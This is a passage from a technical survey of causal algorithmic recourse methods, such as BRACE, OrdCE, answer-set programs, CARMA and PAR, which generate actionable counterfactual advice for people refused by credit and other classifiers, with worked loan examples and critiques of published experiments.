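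Fatemi and colleagues prove that, if the present values determine the noise terms, the result of an intervention is always one of the possible backtracking counterfactuals, because for every profile an intervention can reach, some set of noise terms produces the same profile. In the loan example, setting savings to $30,000 gives the same profile as raising the noise term to $7,500 with salary unchanged. Interventions are therefore a special case of backtracking in terms of the resulting profile, but whether the search picks the intervention's profile depends on the distances.

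They also prove that BRACE can do better than minimal interventions when the equations and the model are linear and the distances are convex. For the same total change in the noise terms, some value of λ gives a profile at least as close to the person's present one. But the theorem measures an intervention by the distance between the two profiles, which includes changes that require no effort. By this measure, the $10,000 raise in the loan example scores 0.253, because the $3,000 of extra savings counts too, and the best intervention is again to save $5,000. The theorem therefore compares how close the profiles are and does not show that BRACE's advice takes less effort.

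Their experiment used the same four features of the German credit data. A 24-year-old woman wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months, and the model classed her as high-risk. The table shows each method's recommendation and the monthly payments.

| Method | Age | Amount | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $89.75 |
| Nearest counterfactual | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.3 |
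| Minimal intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.3 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $123.8 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112.2 |
| Deep backtracking | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76.4 |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that a large rise in the monthly payment makes a recommendation less actionable, and BRACE does better on this measure than the nearest counterfactual and the minimal intervention. Deep backtracking does best, since it is the only method that would lower her payment, but they reject its recommendation because it changes every feature except gender and is far from the original application.

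The nearest counterfactual and the minimal intervention agree because the repayment period has no descendants among the features, so setting it changes no other feature. This result depends on letting the applicant choose the period directly, which Karimi and colleagues did not allow in their experiment. If she could change the period only by asking for a smaller loan, that recommendation would not be available.

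BRACE also returns a profile, so the applicant still has to work out which changes to make and which will follow from the others. With a very large λ and noise measured in standard deviations, BRACE would give the loan applicant the same profile as the Mahalanobis distance, including the $842 of savings that the raise does not produce by itself. To turn the profile into advice, the lender would also have to report the change in each noise term.

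## The order of changes and rule-based planning

A person with a list of changes still has to decide which to make first, and the order can affect how much effort they take. Suppose the lender in the loan example tells the applicant to reach a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000. If the applicant gets the raise first, savings reach $28,000 without any deliberate saving. If the applicant first puts aside $3,000 and then gets the raise, savings end up at $31,000, so the extra $3,000 was unnecessary.

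A minimal intervention avoids this by including only the raise. But when a plan contains several actions, Karimi and colleagues' method treats them as simultaneous.

### Ordered counterfactual explanations

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, search for the changes and their order together. They name two earlier methods that returned sequences. FACE leads a person through a chain of neighbouring real records but takes no account of how features affect one another. OAS puts together a sequence of actions, each with a fixed cost regardless of what the person has already done. In the new method, OrdCE, the effort of a step depends on the steps before it. The program minimises

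distance cost + γ × ordering cost,

subject to the model giving the wanted decision. The distance cost can be any of the usual ones, and γ is a weight that the user chooses.

Their example is a loan applicant with five features: education, job skill, income, working hours per day and health. Each extra level of education adds 1 to job skill, and each unit of job skill adds 6 to income. Each extra working hour adds 4 to income and lowers health by 0.5. The lender's decision depends on income and health.

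An interaction matrix M stores these effects. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is the change in feature j when feature i rises by one unit, through every route in the causal graph. If B holds the weights of the arrows, then B² holds the effects that pass through one other feature, B³ those that pass through two, and so on:

M = I + B + B² + … + Bᴰ⁻¹,

where D is the number of features and I records that each feature changes one for one with itself. The sum can stop there because a graph without loops has no path of more than D − 1 arrows. No arrow runs from education to income in the example, but B² contains 1 × 6 = 6 for that pair. Kanamori and colleagues estimate the arrows with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that assumes linear equations and noise that does not follow a bell curve. These assumptions allow it to infer directions from data. Users can also fill the matrix with experts' estimates or even correlations,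 which would bring back the mistakes of the correlation matrix.

The effort in each step is the wanted change minus what the earlier steps have already caused:

effort on feature j = wanted change in j − Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ × (effort on i),

where the sum covers the features the person has already changed. Suppose that the plan is one more working hour, 4 more units of income and 3 more units of health.

| Order | Effort on hours | Effort on income | Effort on health |
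|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, income, health | 1 | 4 − 4 × 1 = 0 | 3 − (−0.5 × 1) = 3.5 |
| Health, hours, income | 1 | 4 − 4 × 1 = 0 | 3 |

Raising income takes no effort in either order, because the extra hour of work produces the whole increase. An applicant who leaves health until last also has to make up the half unit of health lost to longer hours, so Kanamori and colleagues consider it more reasonable to start with health.

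This saving depends on their assumption that later changes do not affect a feature the person has already changed. If the applicant improves their health by 3 and then works longer hours, the causal graph implies that health falls back to 2.5 above its old level. To end up 3 above it, the applicant needs 3.5 units of effort in either order. The saving is therefore real only if the earlier improvement lasts, for example because the lender has already recorded it.

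The formula can also double-count when a person changes an effect before its cause. Suppose someone raises job skill by 1, then education by 1, and wants 12 more units of income. The formula subtracts 6 for each change, so the income gain appears to need no effort. But education affects income only through job skill. If job skill stays where the person set it, the extra education adds nothing and income ends up 6 short. If job skill rises again, it ends up higher than planned. Changing every cause before its effects avoids both problems.

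OrdCE also tests the decision on a profile that contains only the listed changes. A plan that lists longer hours and higher income but omits the resulting drop in health would pass the test as if health were unchanged, even though the lender considers health. Helpful side effects must also be listed to count. With percentiles as the distance cost, an ordinary search recommended 5 more units of income, while OrdCE recommended 1 more unit of job skill followed by 6 more units of income. The higher income follows from the job skill, so the applicant only has to improve the job skill.

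The distance cost still includes such free changes. In the loan example, with costs as shares of present values, a $10,000 raise followed by $3,000 of savings has a distance cost of 0.253 and an ordering cost of 0.133. Saving $5,000 instead has a value of 0.20 for both. OrdCE therefore selects the raise only if γ is above 0.8.

### Steps in the integer program

The program has a fixed number of steps and an indicator for each combination of step, feature and permitted change. Adding up the indicators for feature j in step k gives σₖⱼ, which is 1 if the person changes that feature in that step. Two sets of constraints then make the plan a sequence:

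Σₖ σₖⱼ ≤ 1 for each feature j

Σⱼ σₖⱼ ≤ 1 for each step k

A plan changes each feature at most once and changes at most one feature per step. Another constraint puts any empty steps at the end so the solver does not examine the same plan several times.

Let aₖⱼ be the wanted change to feature j in step k, and eₖⱼ the effort. The amount that earlier steps have already caused is

εₖⱼ = Σ Mᵢⱼ eₗᵢ,

summed over all features i and all steps l before k. This is linear because the matrix contains fixed numbers. The effort must equal aₖⱼ − εₖⱼ if the person changes feature j in step k and 0 otherwise. With a lower limit L and an upper limit U on the effort, four inequalities achieve this:

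L σₖⱼ ≤ eₖⱼ ≤ U σₖⱼ

aₖⱼ − εₖⱼ − U(1 − σₖⱼ) ≤ eₖⱼ ≤ aₖⱼ − εₖⱼ − L(1 − σₖⱼ)

The upper line forces the effort to be 0 if σₖⱼ is 0, and the lower line forces it to be aₖⱼ − εₖⱼ if σₖⱼ is 1. One constraint in the paper needs a correction. It sets the sum of each indicator over the steps equal to a binary variable, even for the option of leaving the feature unchanged. With four steps, the sum for that option is at least 3, so the constraint should cover only actual changes.

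Step indicators can also require that heart surgery come after treatment for high blood pressure, which a plain inequality could not express. The constraint is that σ for surgery in step k is at most the sum of σ for blood pressure over the earlier steps, so a plan that starts with surgery violates it.

Some pairs of changes can be made in either order. After solving the program, Kanamori and colleagues draw an arrow from each change to every later one and delete the arrows between features that don't affect each other. They then remove any arrow that the remaining ones imply. For example, a plan to change education, then working hours, then job skill becomes a plan in which education must change before job skill, but working hours can change at any time.

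### How much the order saved

The researchers compared OrdCE with a greedy method on four data sets. The greedy method finds the nearest profile and then orders the changes by repeatedly choosing the one that needs the least remaining effort. They allowed four steps and 300 seconds per person, and set γ to 1. The table gives averages for a neural network, with percentiles as the distance cost.

| Data set | Total cost, greedy | Total cost, OrdCE | Ordering cost, greedy | Ordering cost, OrdCE | Seconds, greedy | Seconds, OrdCE |
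|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 3.35 | 1.57 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 12.6 | 183 |
| German credit | 5.38 | 5.03 | 2.27 | 1.76 | 0.15 | 1.44 |
| Wine quality | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4.88 |
| Diabetes | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 4.81 |

OrdCE can always choose the greedy method's plan, so it can do worse only if it runs out of time, and the experiment measures how much it gains. The FICO gain is unusually large; with a random forest on the same data, the total fell only from 3.26 to 3.22. For the large gain, the distance cost (the total minus the ordering cost) rose from 0.30 to 0.73, so OrdCE accepted a more distant profile that was much easier to reach in sequence.

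In one case from the diabetes data, both methods recommended the same four changes in opposite orders. The greedy method started with body-mass index and ended with insulin, at an ordering cost of 0.825. OrdCE started with insulin and ended with body-mass index, at 0.528. The OrdCE order follows the arrows that DirectLiNGAM estimated, but losing weight is a common way to lower blood glucose, so a doctor might well reverse it. The experiments could not detect a wrong order of this kind because they used the same estimated matrix to produce the orders and to score them. Kanamori and colleagues left user tests to later work.

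### Answer-set programs

In OrdCE, order is mainly a matter of cost. Often it depends instead on which steps are possible, and logic programs can state this directly. Answer-set programming describes a problem in rules and leaves a general solver to find every set of facts that fits them. Each rule has a head and a body, and the head must hold whenever everything in the body holds. Here is a small program:

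needs more money

saves more *or* earns more ← needs more money, *not* expects an inheritance

has less free time ← earns more

The top line has no body, so it is a fact. The "or" in the next line offers a choice. The "not" means that the program gives no reason to believe the statement after it, and nothing here suggests an inheritance.

A solution, called a stable model or an answer set, must satisfy every rule and contain nothing that the rules don't support. This program has two solutions. In one, the person needs more money and saves more. In the other, the person needs more money, earns more and has less free time. A set in which the person saves more and has less free time is not a solution, because no rule accounts for the lost time. A set in which the person both saves more and earns more is not a solution either, because one of the two is enough to satisfy the rule.

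To test a candidate set of facts, the solver deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, then drops the remaining "not" conditions. The candidate is stable if it satisfies the rules that are left and no smaller subset of it does.

A program can also contain hard and weak constraints, which restrict its solutions. A hard constraint is a rule with an empty head that excludes every model in which its body holds. Models may violate weak constraints, but the solver keeps only the models that violate as few as possible.

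### Counterfactuals as stable models

*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) presents a general answer-set program for counterfactuals. The program starts from the present profile and a list of the values each feature can take. Its main rule applies to any profile that still gets the decision in question, and the rule's head has one option for each feature, which is to change that feature's value. The rule applies again to each new profile until the decision changes, when another rule marks the profile as final. A hard constraint prevents a return to the original profile. Each stable model contains one counterfactual and the intermediate profiles that lead to it.

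Bertossi illustrates this with a decision tree for playing tennis. The tree outputs yes on sunny days with normal humidity, on overcast days, and on rainy days with weak wind. For a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind, the program finds two ways to get a no. One raises the humidity, and the other changes the weather to rain and the wind to strong. Adding a weak constraint against each change leaves only the change in humidity.

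The program scores how responsible each feature value was for the decision, so its output is an explanation and not a plan. The score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of changes that includes the feature and contains no unnecessary change. Humidity scores 1, and weather and wind score ½ each.

If rain never comes with strong wind in some region, one more line is enough:

← rain, strong wind

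This hard constraint removes the solution with rain. It applies to intermediate profiles as well as final ones, whereas a constraint on x′ in an integer program applies only to the final profile. Another such constraint can rule out any profile in which the person is younger than they are now.

Bertossi and Reyes (2021), in *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*, add temperature to the features and use a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies one probability for each feature. They consider a region where humidity depends entirely on temperature: it is normal when the temperature is high, and high when the temperature is medium or low. They delete the option of changing humidity from the head of the main rule and add rules such as

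humidity is high ← temperature is medium.

Humidity can then change only as a result of a change in temperature, a direction that an equation between the two would not express.

The published rules can add profiles to a model but cannot delete them. After a change from high to medium temperature, the model contains both the corrected profile with high humidity and the impossible one with normal humidity, and the search can end at the impossible one if the classifier's decision changes there. An analyst can avoid this by writing an option in the main rule that changes temperature and humidity in one step.

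Users can also query the solutions together. A brave query returns what holds in at least one stable model, and a cautious query returns what holds in all of them. For a rainy day with high temperature, normal humidity and weak wind, the program found ten counterfactuals. Bertossi and Reyes asked whether the wind stayed the same in all of them, and it did not. A refused applicant could ask whether every route to approval requires a higher salary.

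### Planning a path

Dasgupta and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas have developed three systems that apply answer-set programming to recourse. All three use s(CASP), a solver that works backward from a question through the rules, without first writing out each rule for every combination of values.

*Causally Constrained Counterfactual Generation using ASP* (Dasgupta, Shakerin and colleagues, 2024) describes C3G with the example of John, who has a debt of more than $10,000, a bank balance of $40,000 and a credit score of 599. The bank rejects him because his balance is under $60,000 and his score is under 600. A search without causal knowledge recommends raising both, but people can't set their own credit scores directly. C3G uses a rule that clearing debt improves the score, so it recommends that John clear his debt and raise his balance. Clearing the debt raises his score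 to 620. C3G returns the new profile without specifying the order of the changes.

To work out when a loan is not rejected, s(CASP) must derive when each condition fails, so it adds a dual rule, "if not p then not q", to every rule "if p then q". For example, the rule that people without debt have a score of at least 620 leads the solver to derive that people with debt have a score below 620. This inference is correct only if the analyst has listed every cause.

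CoGS also finds the path to the counterfactual. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (Dasgupta, 2025) treats the search as a planning problem, in which a planner looks for a sequence of permitted moves from a starting state to a goal. In its example from the Adult income data, an unmarried man of 28 changes his relationship to "husband", and his marital status then changes to "married". The two features mostly record the same fact, so this path, like CARE's test on the same data, provides little evidence about the effects of real actions. The German credit example goes in the unhelpful direction, from a good rating to a bad one. The paths took between 1.1 and 3.2 seconds to compute.

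*P2C* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to any decision model. It obtains rules that imitate the model and rules for the causal links, finds the goal that takes the least effort, and then plans a path to it. A direct action changes one feature, and a causal action is a change that follows from earlier ones. Only direct actions count toward the effort, as in minimal interventions. In the paper's version of John's case, the bank requires a balance of at least $60,000 and a score of at least 620.

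| Event | Debt | Balance | Credit score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $5,000 | $40,000 | 599 | Refused |
| John raises his balance | $5,000 | $60,000 | 599 | Refused |
| John clears his debt | $0 | $60,000 | 599 | Breaks the causal rule |
| The score follows | $0 | $60,000 | 620 | Approved |

When an action produces a profile that breaks a causal rule, as in the third row, P2C looks for further actions until every rule holds. It tries causal actions first and then deletes the inconsistent profile from the plan. It never visits the same profile twice, and if it runs out of actions, it goes back a step and tries another action. John could also clear his debt before raising his balance. P2C does not score plans by the order of their steps, and it does not model how long each step takes, although a credit score may take months to recover.

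Two experiments compare P2C with other methods. When P2C used the same rules as C3G, its nearest counterfactual had a cost of 0.70 on the Adult data, against 1.01 for C3G, and 2.33 on the German data, against 3.33. On the German data, the cost falls by exactly 1 and the number of features counted falls from four to three, as expected if both systems found the same profiles and P2C did not count a feature that changes automatically as a result of the others. The lower cost is a more accurate measure of effort, but it does not show that P2C found better advice.

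In the other experiment, the researchers gave the counterfactuals from five other methods to a standard planner. In the Adult and German data, the planner's paths included forbidden moves, such as raising a credit score directly, while every P2C path was legal. The standard planner had no causal rules, so this result shows the value of including them in planning but does not compare planners with the same knowledge. In the car data, which had no causal rules, all the paths were legal.

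### Rules and quantities

Rules are easiest to write for categories and conditions. Kothari and colleagues write if-then conditions as inequalities that need an indicator, a large constant and a very small number, and a mistake in any of them changes the meaning. The same condition takes one line in a logic program. Rules can also form a loop, which a standard causal graph forbids. Dasgupta and colleagues write that high debt leads to a low credit score and that a low credit score leads to high debt. These two rules do not specify how much the debt or the score changes in each round, so they cannot be used to predict how far either will move.

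Amounts are harder to express because Bertossi assumes that each feature has a finite list of unordered values. An analyst has to divide continuous features into ranges and add constraints to keep a person out of two ranges at once. His example is a credit-risk estimate with the ranges below 64, 64 to 71, 71 to 76, 76 to 81, and above. Because the ranges have no order, moving to the next range and moving from the lowest to the highest each count as one change. To find the $10,000 raise in the loan example, such a program would need $85,000 and $28,000 among its listed values.

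The solver that Bertossi and Reyes used works with whole numbers, so they entered probabilities as whole percentages, and 4/9 became 45. This rounding could change the decision when two outcomes are almost equally likely.

The systems that use s(CASP) handle numerical ranges better, and CoGS can return an interval instead of a single value. But the causal rules in these papers contain only categories and thresholds, not slopes such as 30 cents of savings for each dollar of salary. The rules also constrain states, so they cannot include a person's noise term. Someone with no debt and a score of 599, perhaps because they have never borrowed, already breaks the rule about debt. P2C requires the starting profile to satisfy every causal rule, so it could not find a plan for this person.

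Learned causal rules make this problem worse. P2C can obtain them with FOLD-SE, an algorithm that learns short rules from data. One of its rules for the Adult data appears to mean that men over 27 are husbands, although the published version has "not male", probably by mistake. The rule's accuracy of 82.3 per cent is respectable for a prediction, but as a causal law it would make every man a husband when he turned 28 and rule out unmarried men over 27. Dasgupta and colleagues say that experts must check learned rules because the algorithm can mistake a correlation for a cause.

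The decision model also has to be a set of rules. If it isn't, P2C labels the data with the model's decisions and trains FOLD-SE to reproduce them. The researchers tested this on four kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests, and measured how often the rules matched the original model's decisions.

| Data set | Agreement between the rules and the original model |
|---|---|
| Adult income | 90.3% to 95.9% |
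| German credit | 81.5% to 85.1% |
| Car evaluation | 91.6% to 97.2% |

In the German data, the rules gave a different answer from the model for about one person in six. The rate could be higher for recommended profiles, because a search for the least effort tends to stop just past the approval boundary, where small differences between the rules and the model matter most. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that every path P2C returns obeys the causal rules and ends in approval by the learned rules, but not necessarily by the model. A lender that uses the system should run the final profile through its model before giving anyone the plan.

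## Causal knowledge as a penalty or a learned generator

Integer programs and planners solve a new problem for each refused applicant, and every answer has to satisfy the causal rules in full. Mahajan and colleagues instead turned causal knowledge into a penalty that grows as a counterfactual departs further from the known equations. They then trained a neural network to produce counterfactuals with a low total loss, which includes this penalty. After training, the network takes only a fraction of a second for each new person.

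### A penalty built from structural equations

The standard search of Wachter and colleagues minimises a loss for missing the wanted decision plus the distance from the person's present values. Mahajan and colleagues keep the loss but change the distance to

Σ distance(x′ᵤ, xᵤ) + λ Σ distance(x′ᵥ, fᵥ(new parents)).

The left sum compares the new and old values of the features without a known equation. The right sum compares the new value of each feature that has a known equation with the value predicted from its parents. The weight λ sets how much departures from the equations matter. A partial causal model is enough because features without a known equation can stay in the left sum.

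As with minimal interventions, a change that follows from another change adds no penalty. But fᵥ gives the average value for people with those parents and leaves out the person's noise term. In the loan example, suppose that the search measures changes in salary as shares of $75,000 and departures from the savings equation as shares of $25,000, with λ = 1. The best answer is then a salary of $90,000 and savings of $27,000. The objective leaves out present savings, so everyone who earns $75,000 gets this answer. The original applicant, with $25,000 in savings, needs a raise of only $10,000, not the recommended $15,000. An applicant with $20,000 in savings needs a raise of $20,000. With a $15,000 raise, their savings rise to only $24,500 and the bank refuses them again.

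Mahajan and colleagues argue that, with squared distances, the penalty amounts to comparing the proposed change with the change the equation predicts. This is true only on average, because the noise terms cancel across many people but not for one applicant.

The weight can also change the advice. If λ is below two thirds, the best answer in the example is to raise savings to $30,000 and leave salary unchanged, which works for both applicants. Mahajan and colleagues tuned their weights, which ranged from 0.1 to 5,999 across methods and data sets.

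They also still apply a feature's equation when the person changes that feature, because people can rarely set a feature independently of its causes. Their example is house rent, which cannot exceed income. If people can set the feature freely, the analyst moves it to the left sum, which removes the arrows into it. The analyst therefore has to treat savings the same way for everybody, whereas the switch in the integer program lets the solver choose the treatment for each applicant.

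### Penalties for simple rules

Analysts often know a rule but not its equation. For a feature that can only rise, such as age, the penalty is max(0, old age − new age), which is zero unless age falls. For a rule that one feature rises with another, Mahajan and colleagues fit a straight line to the data, with a penalty that discourages a negative slope. They then use the line in place of fᵥ. The line describes how the two features vary across people, so it also ignores the person's noise term.

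### The generator

The network is a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder turns a person's profile and the wanted decision into a bell-shaped distribution over ten hidden numbers. The method draws a point from this distribution, and a decoder turns the point and the wanted decision into a new profile. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Mahajan and colleagues instead train theirs to minimise the sum of three terms:

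- the distance between the new profile and the old one, which the causal penalty can replace or extend
- a loss that is lowest when the model prefers the wanted decision by a set margin
- a penalty on hidden distributions that stray far from a standard one for the wanted decision

Drawing several points gives several counterfactuals for the same person. On the Adult income data, this approach took less time than an earlier method for about 40 or more people, even counting training time.

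Some limits are hard to write as a formula, so another version of the method learns them from examples. The trained generator produces counterfactuals, and people label each one as feasible (1) or infeasible (0). Further training then adds the term

(label − similarity)²,

where the similarity is 1 if the generator's new output matches the labelled example and approaches 0 as they move apart. The generator therefore moves towards examples that people accepted and away from those they rejected. Labels from one user could also teach it that person's own limits, such as being unable to move to another city for family reasons.

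### How often the counterfactuals obeyed the rules

Mahajan and colleagues used three data sets. The simplest has 10,000 artificial records in which one feature rises with two others. The Sangiovese data come from a known causal model of grape growing, in which the number of bunches should rise and fall with the number of sprouts. The third set has 15,691 people from the Adult data, chosen so that high income was correlated with youth, so a method that follows the data may lower a person's age.

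The baseline, CEM, uses an autoencoder to keep counterfactuals close to the training data. It scored 0 on the artificial data and about 40 per cent on the other two datasets. All the causal methods scored higher. The version with labels did best on the artificial data, the one with known equations on the Sangiovese data, and the one with simple rules on the Adult data. Nearly all the counterfactuals, including CEM's, produced the desired decision.

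The score of 0 is less dramatic than it looks because, for the artificial and Sangiovese data, the score is the harmonic mean of two shares, one for cases where the causes rise and one for cases where they fall. It is 0 if either share is 0. With 100 labelled examples, nearly 80 per cent of counterfactuals obeyed the rule that age must not fall, whereas one inequality in an integer program would enforce it every time. A fixed rule defined feasibility in all the experiments, so they do not show how well the method works when users disagree.

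For the Adult data, one rule required age to rise with education. But its penalty had only separate terms against a fall in age and a fall in education, and no term linking the two features. The generator's examples may have satisfied the rule mainly because the generator tended to raise age anyway. For a 41-year-old man, it gave ages from 45 to 47, while CEM produced two examples with a master's degree, one at age 41 and one at 40. All three of the generator's examples also changed his race from "other" to "white", since no rule covered race.

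### Filtering in DiCE

DiCE, the method in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards sets whose members differ from one another. A user can list pairs of features and specify which feature in each pair causes the other. After the search, a filter discards any counterfactual that changes a cause but not its effect. In the loan example, the filter would keep the advice to save $5,000 and discard a $25,000 raise with unchanged savings, but it could not correct the raise to $10,000.

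*Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) presents C-DiCE, which accounts for causal constraints when generating counterfactual examples. Four data scientists who knew the data sets proposed one-feature and two-feature rules, and the researchers kept only those on which all four agreed. Users ranked the resulting examples above DiCE's, which suggests that the advice looked more sensible to them, but nobody tested whether it would work.

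### CARMA: a network that proposes interventions

The generators described so far return a profile, whereas Majumdar and Valera (2024), in *CARMA*, train networks to return the intervention. An exact search has to consider every combination of features the person might act on, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra feature. Majumdar and Valera note that all applicants share the same causal model and decision model, so the best action is a function of the person's features. A network can learn to approximate this function, which avoids repeating the search for each applicant.

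CARMA needs a causal graph, a sample of data and a decision model with usable gradients, but not the structural equations. Earlier work had estimated unknown equations with Gaussian processes but still solved a separate problem for each person. CARMA instead learns the causal mechanisms with a causal normalising flow, an invertible neural network that follows the graph. The flow performs abduction by turning a person's features into latent values, one per feature, which play the role of the noise terms. It performs prediction by turning latent values back into features. The latent values match the noise terms only if the equations are smooth and meet the usual conditions for a unique structural counterfactual.

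CARMA intervenes in this latent space. To set a feature to a chosen value, it keeps the flow's equations and changes that feature's latent value until the equations produce the chosen value. Backtracking also keeps the equations and changes the noise terms, but CARMA changes only the latent values of the features the person acts on, so it gives the same profile as an ordinary intervention.

Two networks choose the action, and both take the person's latent values as input. The mask network gives each feature a probability that the person should act on it. The action network then proposes new latent values for the selected features. During training, the flow turns these values into a full profile. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the size of the deliberate changes and a loss for failing to get approval. This requires no examples of the best action. Selecting a feature is a yes-or-no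 choice, which has no gradient, so the method samples the choice to compute the result and uses the probability to compute the gradient.

Majumdar and Valera compared CARMA with a search that used the true equations and solved a separate problem for each person. They also included DiCE-VAE, an autoencoder without a causal model. The table gives results for 2,364 people in loan data generated from known equations.

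| Measure | Separate search with true equations | CARMA | DiCE-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 53.6 seconds | 1.17 milliseconds | 0.48 milliseconds |
| Found an action (coverage) | 100% | 99.94% | 99.98% |
| Action works under the true equations | 100% | 99.95% | Not applicable |
| Cost | 6.25 | 6.69 | 13.32 |
| Features the person acts on | 1.88 | 2.89 | 4.0 |
| Model's probability of approval afterwards | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

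CARMA was about 46,000 times as fast as the separate search, not counting training. Its cost was 7 per cent higher in the paper's table, but the text reports a wider gap, 7.13 against 5.19. Its advice involved acting on one more feature on average and left a larger margin above the approval threshold. Majumdar and Valera suggest that this margin might make the advice more robust to small errors in the data, but they did not test this.

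In two of the six smaller data sets, CARMA's average cost was lower than that of the separate search. No method can go below the true minimum, so the separate search was probably only approximate there. The check against the true equations is stronger than the one in Karimi and colleagues' experiment on German credit data, which relied on estimated equations. But CARMA always had the correct graph, so its high validity does not show what happens when an arrow is wrong or missing.

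### Soft and hard limits compared

An applicant may be unable to change a feature that most people can. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) extends CARMA to such cases with iCARMA, which gives each person their own mask to stop the mask network from selecting features they rule out. Training on randomly sampled masks lets one model serve people with different limits. *DiCoFlex* (2025) also accepts masks at inference time, and its flow produces several counterfactuals in a single pass, but it does not use causal rules.

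In iCARMA, the mask is a hard limit, while plausibility is only a penalty. Budde and colleagues compared iCARMA with a grid search that used the true equations and treated plausibility as a hard limit too. They counted a new profile as plausible if it was at least as likely in the data as the old one.

| Features each person can change | Grid search: valid (all plausible) | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: plausible |
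|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two changeable features, iCARMA found a valid action for almost everyone, but at most 48.1 per cent of people got one that was also plausible, compared with 53.9 per cent for the grid search. The grid search gave the others no advice, while iCARMA recommended less likely profiles to them. Because someone with an unlikely profile can still get the loan, a penalty may be the better choice here. A penalty is riskier for a limit that no one can break, such as age never falling.

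The same difference appears with preferences. Budde and colleagues simulated people who ranked the four features by how hard they were to change. Without the rankings, iCARMA recommended changing the least preferred feature to 85 per cent of them. With the rankings in the cost function, it did so for between 3 and 4 per cent. That is a good result if the feature is only hard to change, but the recommendation is useless to someone who cannot change it at all, and only the mask rules it out.

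### Building rules into the output

A trained generator can also obey a causal rule every time if its design rules out the forbidden combinations. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) divides every feature into categories or ranges, and its network scores each one. For a feature that can only rise, the method blocks the values below the present one. The paper's formula gives these values a large positive score, but blocking them requires a large negative one. For a rule that links two features, the method adds the two features' scores for every combination and blocks the combinations that break the rule.

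Suppose keeping a bachelor's degree scores 1, getting a master's scores 3, staying the same age scores 2, and being older scores 0.5. A master's at the same age has the highest total, 5, but the rule blocks this combination, so the method chooses a master's at an older age, which totals 3.5. Sabu and colleagues call age the cause and education the effect, while Mahajan and colleagues read it the other way around. The mask is the same either way because it only compares changes.

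The table compares PAR with DiCE and with the integer program of Němeček and colleagues. PAR can run a short local search after its generator to remove unnecessary changes and repair failed ones.

| Data and method | Valid | Obeyed the causal rules | Distance | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, DiCE | 99.8% | 83.7% | 9.10 | 18.4 |
| Adult, integer program | 92.0% | 100% | 1.68 | 17.7 |
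| Adult, PAR | 93.6% | 100% | 9.23 | 0.20 |
| Adult, PAR with local search | 98.5% | 100% | 6.43 | 1.13 |
| German credit, DiCE | 100% | 72.8% | 7.04 | 145 |
| German credit, integer program | 99.1% | 100% | 0.47 | 2.93 |
| German credit, PAR | 95.4% | 100% | 10.49 | 0.09 |
| German credit, PAR with local search | 100% | 100% | 6.00 | 1.02 |

PAR was faster and satisfied every rule, but even with local search its counterfactuals were about 4 times as far from the person's profile as the integer program's on the Adult data and 13 times as far on the German data. The validity figures are not strictly comparable, because PAR used a separate decision model trained on the divided features. DiCE's scores may also overstate how well it follows the rules, because a counterfactual that leaves education unchanged cannot break a rule about rising education.

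The masks guarantee that a counterfactual follows the rules, but whether it gets the desired decision still depends on training. They also handle only rules about which features increase together, so they cannot calculate how much savings will grow after a raise. Unlike iCARMA, PAR needs a new generator for each set of unchangeable features.

### Speed without proof

Gradient training suits neural networks and logistic regression, and it can handle models too large for an integer program. It does not suit decision forests, whose output changes in steps and so has no useful gradient, but Parmentier and Vidal's integer program handles them exactly. For models without gradients, Majumdar and Valera suggest genetic algorithms, which would require changes to CARMA's training.

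When a trained network fails to find a valid action, the lender cannot tell whether one exists. In the loan data, CARMA missed an average of one or two people out of 2,364, and the separate search found an action for each of them. With one changeable feature, iCARMA failed for 16.4 per cent of people, and its output does not show which of them had no valid action. An auditor who wants to know who has no recourse therefore needs an exact solver.

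A lender could combine the two approaches by generating profiles with the network, testing each one against the decision model and the rules, and running a separate search only for those that fail. On the loan data, this search would take about a minute for each of the one or two people whose profiles fail. The test would catch profiles that break a rule or would still be refused, but not a mistake in the causal model, such as a reversed arrow between salary and savings.

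## Recourse when the causal model is incomplete

The integer program with switches recommends a $10,000 raise because the analyst has supplied the arrow from salary to savings, the figure of 0.3 and an equation that adds a noise term. The analyst has also assumed that no hidden factor affects both features and that the applicant's unmeasured circumstances will be the same at the next application. In practice, some of this knowledge is usually missing. Which part is missing determines how the search should handle the gap and how useful more data would be.

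### An effect known only as a range

Suppose again that the analyst of the loan example from Karimi and colleagues knows only that the applicant will save between 20 and 40 per cent of a raise. Written as an inequality, this range let the program count on 40 per cent and recommend too small a raise. A guarantee requires the raise to work for the least favourable share. If β is the share, a raise of s increases the total by s + 5βs, so the condition is

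s ≥ 25,000 / (1 + 5β), for every β from 0.2 to 0.4.

The right side is largest at β = 0.2, so the required raise is $12,500. The problem remains a linear program, with 0.2 in place of the unknown share.

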